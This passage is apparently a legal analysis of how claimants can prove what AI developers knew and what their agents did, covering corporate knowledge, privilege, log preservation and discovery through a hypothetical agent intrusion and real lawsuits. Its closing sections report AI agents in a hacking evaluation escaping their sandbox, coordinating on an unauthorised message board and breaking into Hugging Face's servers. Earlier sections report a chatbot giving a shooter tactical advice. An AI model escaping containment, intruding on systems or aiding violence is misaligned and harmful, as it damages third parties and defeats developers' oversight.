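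AI developers also keep far more records than the ferry company did. The captain of the Herald could not see the bow doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut unless told otherwise. Halden would have launch reviews and test results, and would need to assume much less.

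## Company records as proof of what a developer knew

Halden's test results and launch reviews would show what information the company held. But to prove recklessness or actual knowledge, Orrin must usually show that a person at Halden was aware of the danger. A frontier developer stores far more information than its staff will ever read, so its records may contain evidence of a danger that nobody at the company knew about.

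The Supreme Court distinguished receiving information from knowing it in *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). A former Intel employee had received documents explaining how his retirement plan invested his money, but testified that he did not remember reading them. The Court held unanimously that receiving the documents did not give him "actual knowledge" of their contents. The case concerned a time limit in a pension statute, but the Court relied on the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It added that a court could infer actual knowledge from other evidence, such as electronic records showing that a person opened the documents, or evidence that he acted on the information in them.

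### How a company knows something

American courts generally treat a company as knowing whatever an employee learns that matters to that employee's job. If a junior engineer whose job is to test Halden's agent watches it break into a practice server, courts would generally treat Halden as knowing that the agent can do so. The engineer does not have to be senior, which is the main difference from the directing-mind rule that defeated British manslaughter cases. The American rule has an exception for employees who act against the company, such as an engineer who hides the result to sell it to hackers.

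Seniority still matters for punitive damages. To win them from a company in California, a plaintiff must trace the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent who took part in it, authorised it or approved it afterwards. The junior engineer's knowledge could therefore help Orrin recover its $4 million, but it would not support punitive damages unless the warning reached someone with real authority over company policy.

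Often no single employee knows enough. Suppose the engineer knows that the agent breaks in when it meets a certain kind of login page, and a product manager knows that customers will send it to millions of such pages. Neither knows what the other knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and should not escape liability because they divide knowledge in the same way.

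Pooling works better for proving that a company knew certain facts than for proving that it had a guilty state of mind. Even in *Bank of New England*, jurors had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, either through an employee who did so or through flagrant indifference to its duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court set aside a False Claims Act verdict because the trial judge had let jurors infer a guilty state of mind by combining innocent knowledge held by different people. On that view, Halden would know both facts about its agent, but nobody there would have consciously disregarded the risk.

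A negligence claim avoids this difficulty, because failing to put the facts together can itself be careless. At General Motors, some engineers knew that an ignition switch could slip out of position while a car was moving. Colleagues investigating why airbags had failed did not realise for years that the slipping switch also turned the airbags off. The defect killed more than a hundred people. A plaintiff could argue that a careful car maker would have made the connection, without identifying any employee who had done so.

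The law also treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as knowing of the patent. The Court's test for wilful blindness requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

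A Halden manager who suspects that a test report is bad and tells the engineer not to send it would meet both requirements, but a manager who skips the test to save two weeks, with no particular suspicion about the result, would not. The doctrine therefore does little to reduce the incentive not to test, which is strongest before anyone has reason to suspect a specific danger.

Constructive knowledge fills part of that gap, but the claimant must still show what a reasonable developer would have learned, and when, from published research, customer complaints or other companies' accidents.

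### Lawsuits over what OpenAI knew

Several lawsuits against OpenAI depend on how far worrying information got within the company. They differ mainly in whether the information was only stored on a server, triggered an automated warning, or reached people who then made a decision.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, which draws on chat logs its reporter obtained, describes ChatGPT giving the accused man tactical advice just before he opened fire. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that the chatbot encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has acknowledged finding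 an account associated with him shortly after the attack, and says it then gave information to the police.

If nobody at OpenAI read the messages in time, the plaintiff cannot prove actual knowledge. The plaintiff could argue instead that reasonable monitoring would have caught the messages, but would then have to prove what a better system would have flagged, how fast a person would have reviewed it, and that the police could still have acted. The last point is especially hard to prove for messages sent minutes before the shooting.

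The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Agency law attributes the knowledge of people to a company, so it is unclear whether a score that no employee saw counts as knowledge. The family's better argument is that a company that builds software to find such messages should look at what the software finds.

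They also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, which is testing that tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. This could be true even if the model passed its safety tests, as OpenAI maintains, because a model can pass a shortened set of tests. The most useful records would be the staff's request for more time and the reply to it. A request that said only that staff needed another month would show that managers knew the testing was incomplete. A request that said staff had not yet checked long conversations with suicidal teenagers would come much closer to showing that managers knew of the danger that the family says killed their son.

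In October 2025, the family amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct, relying partly on changes to OpenAI's published instructions on how its models should handle conversations about suicide. A company cannot deny knowing what its own published rules require, so such documents are unusually good evidence of what it chose, though weaker evidence of what it expected would result.

The Tumbler Ridge suits come closest to proving actual knowledge. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to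 tell the police. The company banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. It discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

The plaintiffs, by contrast, claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One complaint alleges that the company's leaders rejected the safety team's advice and only deactivated the account (Michigan Public, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. His apology confirms that OpenAI knew about the account and did not report it, but it does not establish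 that anyone there expected a shooting.

OpenAI's statements are enough to show that people there reviewed the account for danger, but what they concluded is still in dispute. If the two employees did write that the threat was credible, their knowledge would be easy to attribute to the company, because assessing such threats was their job. Their warning would also help prove recklessness, since it would show that someone had told the decision-makers about the risk. But a record of disagreement can also help the defence. If managers discussed the recommendation, compared the messages with a written policy and gave reasons for rejecting the recommendation, OpenAI could present the same documents as proof of care.

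Jurors would also need to know how often reviewers made such recommendations, because one made twice a year should have alarmed managers more than one made every day. OpenAI's records of other referrals and refusals would show the frequency, though they concern users unconnected to the case.

Whether the families can use OpenAI's changes to its referral policy as evidence depends partly on when it made them. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, means or date, and it would have referred the account to the police under the revised policy. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of this work came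 before the attack. The rule would not exclude evidence of changes made by then, and the families could ask whether anyone had applied the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

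One complaint also relies on what OpenAI knew about its users in general. It alleges that company leaders knew people had used ChatGPT to prepare three attacks before the June 2025 ban: a bombing in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland and the Florida State shooting. OpenAI's acknowledgement about the Florida account supports part of this allegation. The plaintiffs also say a help page told banned users how to open a new account with a different email address, which could show that OpenAI should have expected the shooter to return.

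General knowledge of this kind helps a negligence claim, which depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, but it helps less where the law requires knowing participation in a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had knowingly helped the Islamic State by failing to remove its supporters. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies' awareness that terrorists were among their users did not connect them closely enough to the attack.

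By November 2026, OpenAI had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. McIntyre reports that the company claims free-speech protection for conversations with chatbots and denies having any duty to warn the police. One plaintiff argues that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users and relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor the chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, the families could lose even after proving what the reviewers believed.

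The parties also dispute which country's courts should hear the case, partly because of where the evidence is. OpenAI contends that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and easier to obtain there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. OpenAI is probably right about evidence of the shooter's life and the police response, but the plaintiffs have the better argument about evidence of what the company knew.

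In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT by 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling concerns secrecy rather than fault. The conversations will show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read, but not what they did read or what they told their managers.

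### A knowledge claim that failed before discovery

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could describe OpenAI's internal debate because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported on it. In *xAI v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's AI company had no similar account of what happened inside OpenAI, and its claim failed before discovery.

xAI alleged that an engineer named Li had revealed its trade secrets in a presentation to OpenAI while applying for a job there. Federal trade-secret law required xAI to show that OpenAI knew, or at least had reason to know, that it was hearing secrets it should not have. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. The first complaint pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time and not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", in the judge's words, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff,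 Code* (2026) quotes.

The new complaint contained much more detail. It alleged that specialists in the relevant techniques had interviewed Li, that his slides described xAI's training methods, and that the first slide bore the words "confidential material". Judge Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she found an innocent explanation for every step from the label to OpenAI's knowledge:

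- Li might have used the slides as speaking notes without showing or reading out the label.
- The interviewers might have thought it referred to Li's own agreement with OpenAI to keep his recruitment confidential.
- Even if they knew that xAI considered the material confidential, they might not have known that it was a trade secret rather than merely sensitive.

The judge required xAI to allege facts that tended to rule out these explanations. She contrasted xAI's case with an earlier one in which a company allegedly received a report with its rival's name and "Internal Only" on the cover, and was told not to show it to others. Li had also refused, in separate litigation, to say whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI. The judge reasoned that even if his silence implied that he had shared them, it did not show what OpenAI understood.

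Better allegations about knowledge would not have saved this part of the claim, because the judge also held that merely receiving a secret is not illegal. xAI might have had even more trouble at a later stage. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how xAI could ever have shown that a particular stolen method shaped a finished model.

xAI had asked for a six-month pause so that it could use evidence from other litigation to improve its complaint. The judge had refused, because a plaintiff must investigate before suing. xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI is seeking $1 million in legal fees for what it calls a bad-faith suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

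The appeal has some chance. The same appeals court held in *Starr v. Baca* (2011) that a complaint should not be dismissed if both sides' explanations are plausible, and specialists who hear a competitor's engineer describe its training methods arguably realise that they are hearing secrets. For now, though, the decision is a warning to anyone suing a developer under a statute that requires knowledge. If Orrin alleged only that a test report was on Halden's shared drive, Halden could answer that no manager opened it, or that whoever did thought another team had fixed the problem. Orrin would need an insider or a leaked message to rule out those explanations, so legal protection for whistleblowers would matter a great deal. An ordinary negligence claim is safer at this stage because Orrin can rely on what Halden should have done.

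### What can keep records out of reach

A claimant who reaches discovery still won't see everything. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company's staff and its lawyers made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees at every level but held that it does not protect the underlying facts. If Halden's engineer tells a company lawyer that the agent broke into three practice servers, Orrin cannot obtain the message, but it can ask the engineer under oath what the agent did.

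Attorney-client privilege is a bigger obstacle to proving what a developer knew than to proving what happened, because test results remain available while discussions showing how seriously a manager took them may not. A company cannot protect a launch review simply by copying in a lawyer. Federal courts in California ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, although the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has accepted legal advice as one of several significant purposes. Under either test, a developer has an incentive to include lawyers in its frankest conversations about risk.

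Investigations after an accident are harder to classify. Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant through its lawyers after a data breach in 2019, then argued that Mandiant's report was confidential because it expected to be sued. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020. Capital One had already been paying Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators, so it probably would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. General Motors published an outside law firm's report on its ignition switches, but a judge ruled in 2015 that the lawyers' notes of their interviews with employees could stay confidential, so victims did not learn what each witness had told the investigators.

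A company can lose attorney-client privilege by claiming that it acted in good faith. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), an appeals court held that if the defendant had testified that he believed his conduct was lawful, he would have opened his lawyers' advice to questioning. Developers who invoke the good-faith exception in SB 53 run the same risk.

Plaintiffs can also miss records because nobody searches the files of the employee who has them. The two sides usually agree on a list of "custodians", the employees whose files the company will search. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, the plaintiffs were asking in February 2025 for "yet another" custodian, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If Orrin does not know who read the test report, its list may omit the one manager whose reply would prove recklessness.

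Courts protect trade secrets less strongly than legal advice. Judges rarely let a developer withhold relevant documents entirely. Instead, they issue protective orders, which typically let the other side's lawyers and experts read the documents but not publish them. The jury may still see the documents, but another victim with a similar claim may never learn that they exist.

A company needs stronger reasons to keep documents secret once a party has filed them with the court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Seal* in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright case, shows the judge considering each exhibit separately. He sealed many exhibits and a brief about privilege, accepted Meta's redactions in two other exhibits and refused to seal four. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI wanted to keep all the shooter's conversations secret and cited Canadian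 privacy law, the police investigation and an American statute on electronic communications. Judge Corley rejected these arguments because the provincial government opposed secrecy, the police had not asked for it, and OpenAI had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT. She agreed to withhold only advice on making weapons and explosives.

Settlements can end a lawsuit before most of the evidence comes out. They often require plaintiffs to keep the terms confidential and return the company's documents. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, after which witnesses to the shooting filed thirty more suits. If the mediation had succeeded, the victims might have been compensated sooner, but the public would probably have learned less about the June 2025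 review.

Customers who agreed to arbitration in the terms of service face a further obstacle. Arbitration is private, usually allows less discovery and produces no verdict that later victims can cite. It would be a bigger obstacle for the company that sent Halden's agent to collect prices than for Orrin, which never agreed to any terms. Even users who agreed to terms can sometimes avoid arbitration. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force it on ChatGPT users who were suing the company under competition law.

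### Staff warnings in the press

Some warnings reach the public without a lawsuit. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

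A plaintiff could not use the Axios article to prove that the models were dangerous, because it repeats statements made outside court, which the hearsay rule generally excludes as proof that they are true. The rule still allows a plaintiff to use a warning to show that the company received it. Both companies responded to Axios, so neither could easily deny knowing after that date that some of its own staff were worried.

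That would still prove little about a particular accident. Orrin would have to connect the general worry to agents that break into other companies' systems, and to the model that Halden released. Employees may also have raised concerns about a version that the company later fixed or never sold. An internal message in which an employee names the model, describes the behaviour and asks a manager to delay the launch would be far better evidence. The article would be most useful to a plaintiff in discovery, as a reason to request such messages and the names of the people who wrote them.

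### Which records prove knowledge best

The table ranks records by how well each would prove actual knowledge if it predated the harm. The order is a judgement based largely on the reasoning in *Sulyma*, and a very specific record could outrank a vague one from a higher row.

| Rank | Record | What it shows | What the developer could still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A decision-maker's reply to a specific warning, such as "ship it" | Awareness of the risk and a choice to accept it | The writer thought another safeguard covered it |
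| 2 | Action in response to the danger, such as banning an account or starting a repair | Somebody understood that there was a problem | They thought the problem was smaller |
| 3 | A tester's or reviewer's written conclusion, sent to a manager | The author's awareness, which counts as the company's | The manager disagreed or never read it |
| 4 | Minutes of a launch meeting that list the risk | Those present had a chance to discuss it | Nobody explained how serious it was |
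| 5 | A log showing that a manager opened the test report | The manager had the report on screen | The manager did not reach the relevant page |
| 6 | An email with the report attached | The manager received it | The manager never opened it |
| 7 | An automated flag that no employee reviewed | The company's software detected something | No person knew, and most flags are false alarms |
| 8 | Stored conversations or test data that nobody examined | The company had the information | No person or program had noticed it |

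The records in the lower rows are still useful in a negligence case. An unread flag may be good evidence that Halden should have looked for a danger, even if it is poor evidence that Halden knew of it. A lack of higher-ranking records is weak evidence of innocence, because managers can answer by phone or in a privileged meeting.

Testimony can fill such gaps. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. A former executive who had run the testing programme testified that senior managers knew of the danger and of cheap ways to reduce it but approved production anyway. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

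According to Mother Jones, one of the Tumbler Ridge complaints compares OpenAI to Ford. OpenAI's admitted review of the account is similar to Ford's crash tests because both showed a possible danger to employees whose job was to look for it. To complete the comparison, the plaintiffs need evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers told the people who decided not to call the police.

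## Logs and preserved models as proof of what an AI system did

Staff messages can show what people at a developer knew, but to prove what its AI system did, a claimant needs automatic software logs and sometimes a working copy of the model. Orrin's own server logs would show that somebody gained administrator rights one night and overwrote the firmware, but they might not show whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, whose model it was, or what the customer had asked it to do.

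### What each record can prove

| Record | What it could prove for Orrin | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The customer asked only for freight prices | Whether Halden should have expected a break-in |
| Tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software | The agent sent the command that overwrote the firmware, and when | Why it did so |
| Reasoning text, the working that some models write out before they act | The agent had registered that the page required a login | Whether anyone at Halden read the text |
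| Monitoring alerts | Halden's software flagged the intrusion at a known time | Whether a person looked, and what they concluded |
| Model version | Which weights were running, and so which test reports matter | How that version behaves under other settings |
| System settings: standing instructions, permitted tools, active safeguards | Halden had switched off a filter for destructive commands | Who made that choice, and why |

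Tool calls are the best evidence that the agent caused the damage, while alerts and settings are better evidence of whether Halden was careful. Reasoning text can look like a confession, but if the agent wrote that it had no permission to enter, that would not prove that any person at Halden knew. It would help Orrin mainly by showing what Halden could have noticed if a person or another program had been reading. Reasoning text is also becoming a less complete record, because newer models do more of their work without writing it down.

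After a court ruling on shopping agents in August 2026, HaystackID, a company that collects electronic evidence, warned that these records can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. Orrin might therefore need the customer's files as well as Halden's.

### Getting a log into evidence

Before jurors can see a log, the side offering it must authenticate it. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the record is what that side claims. An engineer might explain how the software makes each entry and why the entries are accurate. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person give this explanation in a written certificate instead of testifying. A certificate can also authenticate a copy by showing that its hash matches the original's. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents,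 and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash.

The hearsay rule rarely excludes logs, because it covers statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay. By the same reasoning, a judge could admit an agent's tool calls and reasoning text. Halden could still argue to the jury that the entries are incomplete or wrong. If Orrin's timeline came from an expert's analysis of the logs, the expert's testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702.

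### When the log is gone

A party must start preserving evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If Halden deletes agent logs after 30 days and first hears from Orrin on day 45, Halden has usually done nothing wrong, unless a statute required it to keep them. Orrin should write to Halden as soon as it suspects an AI agent was responsible, even before it knows whether it has a case.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs electronic information that a party lost after that duty began. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery. What the judge can do then depends on why the information was lost:

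- If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting Orrin tell jurors about the missing logs.
- If the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information in the lawsuit, the judge can also presume that it was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or enter judgment against the party.

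An adverse inference belongs to the second group, so even serious carelessness is not enough to justify one. Some courts used to allow adverse inferences for negligent losses, as the federal appeals court in New York did in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002). The drafters of the current rule, which took effect in December 2015, rejected that approach. They reasoned that a person who destroys a document to keep it from an opponent probably thinks it is damaging, but a document lost by accident could have helped either side. They also worried that companies were storing enormous amounts of data for fear of sanctions.

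That reasoning is sound for an ordinary business dispute, but it is harsh on a claimant whose evidence is all in the defendant's logs. Suppose a Halden engineer forgets to suspend automatic deletion after Orrin's letter arrives. The judge can let the jury hear about the mistake but cannot tell jurors to presume that the logs showed a break-in. If Orrin has no other evidence connecting the agent to Orrin's servers, it could lose at summary judgment because Halden carelessly let the logs be deleted.

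A party can prove intent to deprive when people leave evidence of it. In litigation over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had left employees to decide whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In surviving messages, some employees asked to turn the chat history off when a conversation became sensitive. Donato told jurors that they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and that December they found for its opponent, Epic Games. In *Hoffer v. City of Yonkers* (2025), an appeals court held that a party need only prove intent to deprive by a preponderance of the evidence. But there is little evidence of motive when an agent's logs are deleted every week under a setting chosen long before any dispute.

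### The ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The parties dispute how often ChatGPT gives ordinary users text from the newspaper's articles, and the best evidence is its actual responses to those users. OpenAI kept most conversations, but when a user deleted one, OpenAI normally erased it within 30 days. The newspapers suing OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations, in which case the surviving logs would understate how often ChatGPT reproduced article text.

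On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted conversations stopped on 26 September 2025. The newspapers suing OpenAI kept their right to seek the logs it had already saved.

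The two sides then fought over how many of its tens of billions of stored conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The newspapers asked for a sample of 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that more than 99.99 percent were not. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026.

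A sample of this size is excellent for estimating how often something happens. If an AI system did something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, and the estimated rate would usually be within 14 percent of the truth. That would help prove what a developer should have known about its product. But the sample would be very unlikely to include a particular victim's conversation. Even if OpenAI had held only ten billion conversations, the chance would have been 1 in 500. Orrin would need to request the logs of one customer on one night, which is also much cheaper to answer and less intrusive.

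In the same litigation, OpenAI engineers erased files in November 2024 from a computer the company had set up for the newspapers' experts to search its training data. The newspapers reported losing about a week's work, but told the judge they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. On those facts, they could not have obtained an adverse inference under Rule 37(e).

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

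On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to find a dropped phone.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this package. In 2024, an expert working for them recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, along with a record that Tesla's server had received it. Tesla then found the package on its own systems. Its lawyers admitted at trial that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

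Tesla used the data to emphasise that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking. The plaintiffs used it to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacles ahead and kept steering without warning him. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla owed $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Jurors do not explain their reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much the missing data contributed to the punitive award.

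Rule 37(e) would have been little use to the plaintiffs even if Tesla had acted deliberately, because the data turned out to be recoverable. Other rules penalise a party for failing to produce data it has, but someone must first discover that the party has it. The plaintiffs could do so because they could physically examine the car. Orrin has nothing equivalent to examine, because Halden's agent runs in a data centre. If Halden says it did not keep certain data, Orrin has no chip from which an expert could recover it.

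### Downloaded models and replays

If Halden had published the agent's weights, it would have no usage logs to withhold. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own or rented computers without reporting its use to the developer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, benefited from this after the intrusion described below, when it analysed the attack by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines so that no sensitive data left the company. The developer likewise has no logs when an attacker runs a downloaded model, so the remaining evidence is on the attacker's computers, with any cloud provider the attacker rented from, and in the victim's logs.

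A claimant with incomplete logs might try to replay the incident. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 lets a party test or sample the other side's electronic information as well as copy it, so Orrin could ask to run the agent against a replica of its login page. The test would need the same weights, standing instructions, tools, safeguards and limits on working time as the original run. Halden may have updated the model several times since the break-in, and the current version could behave differently.

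The settings a model ran with can matter as much as its weights. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A developer could therefore replay an incident with today's safeguards and truthfully report that it had failed to reproduce the incident.

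An exact copy of a model may not repeat what the original did, because models usually choose their next words partly at random. If Halden's agent breaks in once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no break-in in *n* runs is 0.99999ⁿ, so Orrin needs about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A thousand runs without a break-in would therefore prove very little. Orrin could improve the odds of reproducing the break-in by starting the replay just before the agent reached the login page, but only if the logs recorded everything the agent had seen up to then.

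### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test of hacking ability got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that did most of the damage. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, together with the company's blog post of the same day, gives these dates:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
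- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** another alert led staff to an internal system that agents had taken over. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and closed the routes it had found.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the evaluations.
- **8–13 July:** agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers.
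- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **19–20 July:** a further alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI admitted publicly that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had a log of about 17,600 actions from the attack, most of which failed. The company could use this log to reconstruct what the intruder had touched. But it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was commercial or downloaded. OpenAI had the prompts, the agents' transcripts, the alerts and the weights, but it did not know about the victim.

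On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records and connected OpenAI's agents to the attack. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. This is strong proof of causation, and the companies shared it without a court order. A developer that expected to be sued might have taken longer to make contact.

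Other victims may never learn that they have a claim. Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed.

### Who got to see the traces

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces (the full record of their actions) and to give the Hugging Face community $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out in late July that nothing forced OpenAI to agree, since Delangue had not sued and no regulator had ordered disclosure. Forlini's (2026) *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail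 and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a transcript.

In early August, fifteen State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve everything related to the intrusion. They warned that failing to do so could bring sanctions if the dispute reached court, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The letter made it hard for OpenAI to argue that it did not expect litigation. The group also asked OpenAI not to punish staff who reported wrongdoing, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led it.

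On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Its definition of the intrusion covers all events described in OpenAI's first blog post and Hugging Face's technical timeline, and anything related to them. It specifies each page as it stood on a particular day in August, which is a sensible precaution because both companies had edited their posts after publishing them. California's attorney general disclosed his own subpoena at the start of October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The subpoenas don't give Hugging Face the documents, but they make the documents much less likely to be lost.

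OpenAI's 37-page August report does not include the traces. It also leaves out the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI did let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, read about 1,300 transcripts on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which some 700 joined the attack. They also reported that, in the instructions OpenAI left out, the agents were told to exploit one specified flaw in a target program and that other methods would fail the test.

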